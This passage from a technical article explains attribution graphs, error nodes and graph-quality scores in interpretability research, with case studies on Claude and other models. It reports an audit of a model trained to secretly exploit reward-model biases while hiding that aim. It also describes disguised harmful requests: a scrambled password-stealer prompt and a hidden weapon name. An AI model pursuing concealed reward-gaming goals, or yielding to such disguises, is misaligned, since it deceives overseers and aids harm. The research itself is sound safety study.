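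Normalisation needs freezing for a similar reason. Suppose two sources write vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles, and the model divides the stream by its total length, which is 5. A later feature that reads the direction of the first source gets 3/5, or 0.6. Without the second source, the original model would divide by 3 instead, and the reading would rise to 1. The local model keeps the denominator at 5, so the reading stays at 0.6.

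The sum is therefore exact for the run being analyzed, but it doesn't always predict what the original model would do after a change. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position, and the error nodes don't account for this omission.

Hanna and colleagues calculate all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients for training. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. To limit this, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* calculates incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential features.

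### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same node. This gives the share of the node's input that comes from each source.

Suppose that an output node receives +3 from a feature and −1 from an error node. Their shares are 75% and 25%. If half of the feature's own input comes from one token of the prompt, that token has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% on the output through this path. Adding up all such paths gives the total influence of each node. If *S* is the table of shares, the total is

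*B* = *S* + *S*² + *S*³ + …

where *S* covers direct edges, *S*² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The method then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and the strongest remaining edges up to 98%. Ignoring the signs ensures that a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The size of the graph depends heavily on the threshold. In the graph of their model completing the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27.

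Many of the remaining nodes are near-duplicates. On a prompt about "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merged them by hand into a supernode, a group of nodes treated as one. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

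Grouping features into supernodes involves judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the supernode for the player includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name, because it plays the same role as the other features on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and left that for readers to check.

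Feature labels can also be wrong. For addition problems, the researchers could check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

The work is also slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that annotating activations by hand took several days for one well-known graph, about the capital of Texas. That experience led to the idea of running related prompts and grouping features by how their activity changes across them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts from the features carrying 95% of the influence and replaces each group with a supernode.

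### The capital of the state containing Dallas

That graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at the correct answer, "Austin", when it has to continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has just memorised the answer to similar sentences.

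In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that raise the probability of "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also feed into the "Austin" features. A direct edge also connects the Dallas features to the "Austin" features, skipping Texas.

All of this describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the general capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the general capital features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the general capital features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

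A more specific test is to replace the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. If it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, swapping these features should not have produced that answer.

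Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. The intervention made "Sacramento" the top prediction at 30% and lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9%. The remaining 9% might come from the shortcut, or from Texas features left out of the group.

These results are good evidence that the models use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but weaker evidence of how much the normal prediction depends on it. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activation, far outside the normal range. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to push features this hard to change the output, and suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

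Some agreement with the graph is also automatic. The intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the direct edges. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important confirmation.

### What an error node is

The Dallas graph works because the dictionary contains features for Texas. Anything the dictionary fails to capture goes into an error node, which is the true MLP output minus its reconstruction. For layer ℓ and token position *p*, its vector is

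*e*(ℓ, *p*) = *y*(ℓ, *p*) − *ŷ*(ℓ, *p*)

Each MLP layer has one error node at every position. The 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a prompt of ten tokens gives 170 error nodes before pruning. With a CLT, the reconstruction at one layer also uses features from earlier layers, so an error at layer 12 may occur because a feature at layer 3 was not active when it should have been.

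Adding the error back makes the reconstruction equal to the true output by definition:

*ŷ*(ℓ, *p*) + *e*(ℓ, *p*) = *y*(ℓ, *p*)

The graph matches the model's output however bad the features are. If a CLT's features were never active, its reconstruction would always be zero, and each error node would contain the whole MLP output. The graph would still reproduce the model's logits exactly, but it would explain nothing about what the MLPs do. Such a match is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the model. A match without the error terms, as in the test where the replacement model agreed with the original half the time, is some evidence of how good the features are. Scores that measure how much influence starts at error nodes also help judge the features.

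In the graph, an error node sends influence forward but receives none, even though the MLP in the original model computed what the error node represents from its input. Suppose the CLT had no features for Texas. The part of the MLP output that represents Texas would then end up in error nodes at the word "Dallas". The graph would show these error nodes promoting "Austin", with nothing leading into them from "Dallas". It would still reproduce the right answer, but it wouldn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

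The errors are also constants, so if someone weakens the Dallas features in the local model, the missing Texas part stays at its recorded value. In the original model, it would probably shrink. This is one way the local model can fall short of mechanistic faithfulness.

### What the errors contain

Researchers often call the unexplained part of a model's activity its dark matter. Some of it probably consists of concepts that the dictionary lacks. Ameisen and colleagues partly attribute their CLTs' errors to such missing concepts, and they found that larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better. That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a larger dictionary could also describe the same concepts more precisely.

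Error nodes are a bigger problem on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that steals passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal got their input. They think this may be because the prompt was so unlike typical text. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose.

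In the most detailed study of such errors, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined only sparse autoencoders, for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained a linear map to predict each error vector from the autoencoder's input activation. The map should have failed if the errors were random noise, but it explained between 15% and 72% of their variance, depending on the autoencoder, and roughly half in a typical case. A linear prediction of the error's size explained 70% to 95% of the variance in size. Larger autoencoders also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

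Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error contains many features that the autoencoder has not yet learned, and that the rest contains fewer. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and language models could describe its features slightly better. These differences are small but in the expected direction. Putting either part back into the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the part that isn't linearly predictable isn't just harmless noise.

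In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict hardly shrank as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat. If this pattern continues, adding features will reduce the error only up to a point. The researchers could also predict up to about 10% of the total error from the autoencoder reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. Some of the error therefore has traceable inputs, although a standard attribution graph shows no inputs to its error nodes.

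None of these measurements used a transcoder, and they may not carry over to one. An autoencoder's error is the part of the activation it failed to copy, whereas a transcoder's error is the part of the MLP's computation it failed to imitate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its learned vectors were closer to the true ones, but a model this sparse suits a transcoder unusually well.

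In ordinary models the advantage is less clear. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) put a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder into Pythia-160M, each with 32 features active at a time. The autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.10% and the transcoder by 1.23%, although the transcoder's features were easier to interpret.

Paulo and colleagues then made a change that gives some direct evidence about transcoder error. They added a skip connection, a matrix that passes the MLP's input straight to the transcoder's output:

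*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *W*_skip *x* + *b*₂

TopK keeps only the *k* most active features, here 32, so the first term is an ordinary transcoder and the second is a skip connection, a linear map that acts on every token. Adding the skip connection cut the increase in loss from 1.23% to 0.73%, and the features remained as interpretable as before. Ordinary transcoders therefore seem to miss part of the MLP's computation that is close to linear and doesn't break down well into a few active features. This resembles what Engels and colleagues found in autoencoders, but Paulo and colleagues did not split the transcoder's error into parts in the same way. The skip connection has no labels, so it reduces the error without making that part of the computation readable. Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work.

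The size of an error can also be a poor measure of its effect on the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a simpler replacement for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, which kept only the most active neurons and passed their combined output through a learned linear map. This replacement reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than the transcoders did, yet it kept the model's predictions closer to those of the original model. Adding further terms to the replacement improved its reconstruction but not its predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

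The comparison wasn't quite even, because the linear map was trained partly to match the model's predictions, which neither of the CLT's two losses rewards. Still, it suggests that a large error vector may have little effect on the output, while a small one in a sensitive direction could change the answer. Attribution graphs partly allow for this, because an edge from an error node measures the error's effect on a later node's input, whatever the length of the error vector.

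## Scores: how much of a graph runs through features

An edge from an error node measures how much one missing piece matters at one point in one graph. To judge attribution graphs as a method, researchers also need to know how much of a model's computation the features cover across many prompts. The strictest test is to run the model without adding the errors back.

### Running the model on features alone

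Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can badly damage the result.

They drew the prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only the prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

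The original model answers every prompt in this set correctly, though without being very sure, and the features alone reproduce about half of those correct answers. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, since the researchers removed the easy tokens. Because the original makes no mistakes on this set, the test provides no evidence about whether the features reproduce a model's mistakes.

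Larger dictionaries agreed with the original more often. At the same number of features, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

Reconstruction error is a less demanding measure because it compares the features' output with the true MLP output at each layer, without letting errors build up across layers. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the CLT for the 18-layer model (21.7% against 11.5%), even though it had three times as many features and almost three times as many active per token (235 against 88). A more capable model presumably has more to represent, but the two CLTs also differed in their training data and sparsity penalties.

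### Two scores for a graph

Neither of these measures applies directly to an attribution graph, because the graph includes the errors and so always matches the original model's output. The useful measure for a graph is the share of influence that passes through features instead of starting at error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both calculated from *B*, the table of total influence that they also use for pruning. With *S* again as the table of input shares,

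*B* = *S* + *S*² + *S*³ + … = (*I* − *S*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Influence only runs forwards through the graph, so the series stops at the longest path, and the matrix inverse gives the same total in one calculation.

The exact definitions of the scores appear in work by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*. For an output node *t*, they are:

replacement score = sum of *B*(*t*, *e*) over all prompt tokens *e*

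completeness score = sum of *B*(*t*, *v*) · *f*(*v*) ÷ sum of *B*(*t*, *v*)

In the completeness score, both sums run over the features and the output node, which has a weight of 1. The number *f*(*v*) is the share of node *v*'s input that comes from tokens and features, not from errors.

Both scores describe a random walk backwards through the graph from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share. The walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, because neither has any inputs. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a prompt token. The completeness score is the share of all steps, over many such walks, that do not land on an error node.

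Suppose a graph has a single chain from the prompt to feature F1, then to feature F2, then to the output. The prompt supplies 90% of F1's input, F1 supplies 80% of F2's, and F2 supplies 90% of the output's. Error nodes supply the rest of each input.

| Node | Share of input explained | Influence on output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| F2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
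| Total | | 2.62 | 2.268 |

The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The completeness score is 2.268 ÷ 2.62, or about 0.87. Each node looks well explained, but over a third of the influence on the output starts at an error node.

Small gaps in what features explain compound along a path. If features explain 90% of the input at every step, the prompt accounts for 59% of the influence after five steps and 35% after ten. For 90% to be traceable after ten steps, features would have to explain about 99% of each node's input.

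The two scores are closely related. A walk can land on an error node only once, since it ends there, so

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) ÷ average number of steps

In the example, the average walk takes 2.62 steps, so the completeness gap is 0.352 ÷ 2.62, or about 0.13. Longer paths therefore raise the completeness score even if the same share of the influence starts at errors. The replacement score is more relevant for tracing an answer all the way back to the prompt.

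### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

This matters when comparing types of transcoder. For one example prompt, using 10 million features in each case, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness scores for the CLT graph (0.80) and the PLT graph (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

The formula above accounts for most of the difference. It implies an average walk of about 2 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. The PLT explains each node's input almost as well, but its longer paths have more chances to reach an error. On a different prompt, the analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the measured average path lengths were 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLT.

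The researchers also averaged the scores over 260 prompts, since one prompt can't establish a general advantage. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

A shorter path may not be a better explanation. If the original model uses the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that the CLT graph skips, part of the CLT's higher score comes from omitting those steps. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real gain in coverage by the score alone, so they also perturb the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

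In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published further comparisons in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and scored their graphs on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs, though not dramatically so, even with roughly the same number of parameters. Matching the number of parameters is important because a CLT is much larger than a PLT with the same number of features.

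In the same experiments, better reconstruction usually led to better graphs among transcoders of the same type, but often didn't when different types were compared. On GPT-2, for example, adding a skip connection (the linear map that Paulo and colleagues used to reduce transcoder error) improved reconstruction but mostly lowered the replacement score.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because a skip connection passes on whatever is in the residual stream, including errors from earlier layers. The reconstruction measure counts all of this output, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from features and tokens. Skip connections did help somewhat overall on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta.

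A replacement model can improve on the strict test while its replacement score gets worse. The researchers further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions, without error correction, closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

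Perhaps the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. This would help when they all run together, but a graph uses the original model's activations, where those mistakes don't occur. Whatever the cause, a replacement model that predicts better doesn't necessarily produce graphs with fewer errors.

### What pruning costs

All the average scores above are for complete graphs. After pruning, the removed nodes' contributions count as error in the scores. In the procedure Lindsey and colleagues describe, each removed feature's output goes into the error node at the same layer and position.

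Ameisen and colleagues report the effect on their graph for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from the first row to the default removes 181 nodes and lowers the score by 0.17. Removing another 28 nodes lowers it by 0.12, more than four times as much per node, because most of the nodes that contribute little are already gone.

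The usual tenfold cut in nodes generally reduces completeness by about 20%. This loss is reasonable for a graph that a person can study, but a pruned graph shows less of the computation than readers would expect from the headline scores.

The simplified diagrams in published case studies show even less. Researchers make them by selecting the parts of a pruned graph they find most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Omitting these parts is sensible when explaining an unusual mechanism, but it means readers can't use the scores to judge how much of the computation a diagram covers.

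Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that combining this with pruning worked best. They estimate that a transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph needs, and that pruning should remove the rest. Relying entirely on training, or pruning much more heavily than this, gave lower replacement scores for graphs of the same size.

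### Results for Qwen3-8B

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, published scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their CLTs had 32,768 features per layer, about 1.2 million in total.

They wanted to use a fixed number of active features more effectively. Some layers needed more features than others. With ten active features in every layer, the share of variance left unexplained was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

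Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features from all layers together. For each token, it multiplies each feature's activation by the length of the vectors that feature writes and keeps the 360 features with the largest products. After training, layer 16 had about 14 active features on an average token, while the last layer had fewer than one. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine, which had lost most of their features.

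The researchers compared this with three other ways of choosing which CLT features are active. One uses learned thresholds, as Anthropic's CLTs do. Another selects the top ten features in each layer. The third sets the total number of active features for a whole batch of training tokens, then estimates thresholds for later use.

| Method of selection | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
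|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top ten in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top features in a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The replacement and completeness scores are averages over the same 100 prompts. The prompts were chosen so that Qwen's top prediction was correct but had a probability below about 82%. The correct token also had to be rare in ordinary text and absent from the prompt.

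With the best method, about 10% of the average node's input came from errors, when nodes are weighted by their influence. But 38% of the total influence on the output started at an error node. As in the worked chain, a modest gap at each step becomes a large one over the whole path.

The learned-threshold CLT had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid errors. A replacement score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many features the graph uses. Cross-Layer TopK did better with 20% fewer active features, so its advantage can't come from using more features.

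The remaining 27% of variance corresponds to a typical error around half the size of the variation in the MLP output that the features are meant to reproduce. Variance measures squared distance, so the relative size of the error is the square root of 0.27, or about 0.52.

### How many more features would it take?

Zhuo and colleagues also measured how quickly the error falls as a dictionary grows. They trained CLTs with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, keeping the number of active features the same. The results fitted a power law:

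unexplained variance ∝ (features per layer)^−0.16

Under this law, doubling the dictionary reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. Halving the unexplained variance takes about 76 times as many features (2^(1/0.16)). For Qwen3-8B, that means roughly 90 million features, three times as many as in Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku. This is a long extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the law over only a fourfold range.

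Adding active features reduces the error even more slowly. In tests with 5 to 20 active features per layer, the exponent was −0.13. Halving the error this way would take about 200 times as many active features, which would defeat the purpose of a sparse description. Increasing both numbers together might be more practical. If the two effects multiply, about eleven times as many of each would be enough, though the graphs would be much larger.

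The number of features actually needed could be higher or lower. A power law assumes that the error keeps falling towards zero, but Engels and colleagues found that part of the error in sparse autoencoders hardly shrank as dictionaries grew. But Cross-Layer TopK raised the replacement score by 0.04 compared with selecting ten features per layer, without adding any features. Better training methods may therefore provide some of the improvement that would otherwise require a much larger dictionary.

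The law also predicts unexplained variance rather than either graph score. Even if the gap at each step halved, a good deal of the influence could remain untraced. In the worked chain, halving all three gaps raises the replacement score from 0.648 to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.81, so almost a fifth of the influence would still start at error nodes.

Computing power limits how soon anyone can check the extrapolation. The number of output vectors in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, because features at each layer write to all the later ones. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by calculating only with the active features, but training larger versions still took too much computing power.

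### What a high score leaves open

Both scores count a feature as covered whether or not anyone understands it. The clearest example comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who built graphs from a model's own neurons and pointed out that keeping every neuron gives a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing is left out to cause error. But that graph just shows the original model's MLPs in full, so a reader understands no more than before.

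A high score is therefore useful only if the graph uses few features and people can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues test interpretability separately, with Claude as the judge. In one test, Claude reads texts that strongly activate two randomly chosen features, then must decide which of the two is active on a new text. In another, it reads two prompts that differ in one important way, along with examples of a feature's activity, and must choose which prompt activated the feature. Larger CLTs did better on both tests.

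These tests check whether a judge can tell features or prompts apart, which is easier than describing exactly what a feature does. When the researchers listed the features most strongly connected to one that predicts the names of games, they labelled several "Unclear". Another feature in their CLT is active on the word "rhythm", Michael Jordan and several unrelated things. In a graph, such features count as fully covered, just as precisely labelled features do.

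Interpretability scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

Ignoring the signs of edges causes a further problem. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error node. The absolute values add to 20, so the error counts for 5% of the total and the node looks 95% explained. But the actual input is 2, and half of it comes from the error. If large positive and negative influences often cancel, the scores will understate how much the errors matter.

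The scores also don't count what freezing the attention patterns leaves unexplained, because this creates no error node. A graph can therefore score well while omitting the most important part of the computation.

Comparing scores between models takes particular care. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are well above the scores for Qwen3-8B, although these CLTs left a similar share of the variance unexplained (20–30%). The higher scores don't show that they are better CLTs, because the prompts were different and Qwen3-8B has more than twice as many layers as either smaller model, which may allow longer paths and more places for errors to enter.

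Scores can also depend on how the evaluation handles the first token of a prompt, which often produces unusually large activations. To keep these from distorting their GPT-2 scores, Lindsey and colleagues added an extra token at the start of each prompt and left it out of the graph. Zhuo and colleagues instead excluded tokens with extreme activations, nearly all of them first tokens, when training their CLTs and measuring reconstruction.

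*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports an average completeness of 0.89 for graphs about 82 entities. Completeness here means the share of input that comes from features the method has sorted into groups, within a graph it has already reduced. This is a different measure from the completeness of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B.

The safest comparisons use the same model, prompts and number of active features, and change only the method under test. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use their scores this way, to track improvements and find prompts on which the method does badly. They don't treat the scores as goals in themselves. When Draye and colleagues trained a CLT to raise its replacement score directly, the results were unstable and noisy.

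An average also hides differences between prompts. Both the Anthropic and Qwen evaluations kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so neither average covers the mistakes that a safety researcher might most want to explain. Lindsey and colleagues add that in many graphs error nodes are "too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. People still have to read a graph to judge whether it gives a useful explanation. Anthropic's researchers found that their graphs gave one for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

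## Case studies: satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though the share is difficult to quantify precisely. They published no list of those prompts, no rule for what counts as satisfying and no ratings by a second reader, so nobody else can check the number, and it is best read as experienced users' impression of their own tool.

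The choice of prompts could change the figure a lot. Researchers who pick short factual questions will probably succeed more often than those who draw prompts at random from real conversations. "Satisfying insight" also requires much less than a complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of prompts with a complete explanation could well be zero.

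The paper presents ten successful investigations, which the researchers call "undoubtedly a biased sample". To guard against fooling themselves, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. They also tried to run these tests only after choosing a case, which made it harder to select cases on the basis of good test results.

### Planning a rhyme

One case study examines how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model, which produces one token at a time, writes most of the second line freely and looks for a rhyme only at the last word.

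The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature they had found in another poem. These interventions changed the last word only when made at the line break. The planned word also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing them led the model to choose wording that suited "habit".

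They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One attempt with "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

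This is good evidence that Claude can choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it, and the random sample makes the evidence stronger than the carrot poem alone. It doesn't show how often Claude plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or it may have planned a word for which the CLT had no feature. The graph would look much the same in either case.

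### A model with a hidden goal

The investigation closest to a safety audit used a model that Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained to have a secret aim involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on fictional documents about biases in these scores, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

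Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for this model. The training text included the fictional documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. One feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the biases or the invented study that described them. When the researchers tested it on 100 short messages formatted as conversations, it was active on all of them. Without the formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem.

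The researchers conclude that the model represents the biases whenever it acts as an assistant, whatever the topic. They found five more features that seemed related, though the texts that activated these were harder to interpret. Each was active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unformatted messages.

In the graphs, these features fed into the behaviour that the biases reward. To test this, the researchers suppressed them by setting them to −10 times their original activation:

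| Behaviour | Normal probability | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911, after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote, after the same list | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows come from 50 sampled answers in each condition. The drops are large, and the trainers never directly rewarded the verse or the advice to call 911. But as with the Texas features, such an extreme change doesn't show how much the features normally contribute.

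The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the graph had only a weak path to this answer through the bias features. Stronger paths ran from ordinary cooking features, such as a group for herbs. Training had rewarded chocolate directly, so the model seems to have learned a habit of recommending it as well as the general aim. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who had found only those features would have missed most of what promoted "Chocolate".

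This audit was much easier than a real one would be. The researchers already knew the goal, and documents in the training data described it explicitly. The CLT was also trained on those documents, so it probably had a feature for the goal. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the method could find a subtler goal that no document states explicitly.

### Partial successes and failures

Some of the published cases also contain results that the proposed mechanism doesn't explain. When a user asks which sport the invented person "Michael Batkin" plays, Claude says it doesn't know. The graphs suggest that features for being unable to answer are active by default and that features for known people or facts suppress them. Strongly activating the "known answer" features cut the probability of a refusal from 99.7% to 9%, and the model named a sport, most often chess. But activating the "unknown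 name" features in a question about Michael Jordan did not produce a refusal, even at strengths that broke the model. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Readers might disagree about whether a graph is a success or a failure, as in one medical example. Given a patient with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. In the graph, those symptoms fed into features for heart failure, as a doctor might expect. But the features for acute coronary syndrome, another possible diagnosis, received only weak input from the symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

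The scrambled request for password-stealing code, with its graph full of error nodes, is a clear failure. Claude refused, so it must have found something objectionable in the disguised words, but the graph didn't show how.

The graphs partly explained Claude's response to another disguised request. The user hid the name of a weapon in the first letters of a harmless phrase and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word, began to comply and then refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph for the first word, different features promoted different letters, and their effects combined only in the output. The model therefore had no internal representation of the weapon until it had written the name, which explains why it did not refuse immediately.

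The graphs did not explain why the refusal came a whole sentence later, because the relevant features were inactive or nearly so, and a graph by default includes only active ones. The researchers compared this case with a direct request and formed a plausible hypothesis that the model had recognised the weapon but had not yet connected it with the request to make one. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon at ten times the level it reached later in the answer, which could make the model refuse at once. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of an immediate refusal to 6% at most.

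Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their method fails to provide insight:

- The reasoning extends over sentences or paragraphs, so no single token contains the decision. Each graph explains only one token.
- The prompt is long. They had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts can also lead to more complicated graphs.
- The model takes many internal steps. Tracing loses information at each one, and the graph becomes harder to read.
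- The prompt contains obscure names or disguised language. The CLT is less likely to have the right features, and error nodes take over.
- The question is why the model did *not* do something.
- The model repeats a word from earlier in the text. The graph then has an edge from that word to the output and little else.

If the method had not been scaled past about a hundred tokens (the second item), the estimate of a quarter covers only short prompts. A model working as an agent reads far more text and often reasons over many paragraphs, so several of the six conditions apply at once. The success rate for such work would probably be lower.

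Even a successful graph consists mostly of the "boring" circuits that published diagrams tend to omit. In an addition problem, for example, many features only make the model more likely to output a number. These features are necessary for the answer, but they don't explain how the model picks the right number.

### What other groups have found

By August 2025, several groups had built their own versions of the method. In the multi-organisation review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these groups reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs were mostly sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. People had also made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, but that count doesn't measure how often they learned anything. Researchers from the original Anthropic team helped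 write the review, so it isn't an outside assessment.

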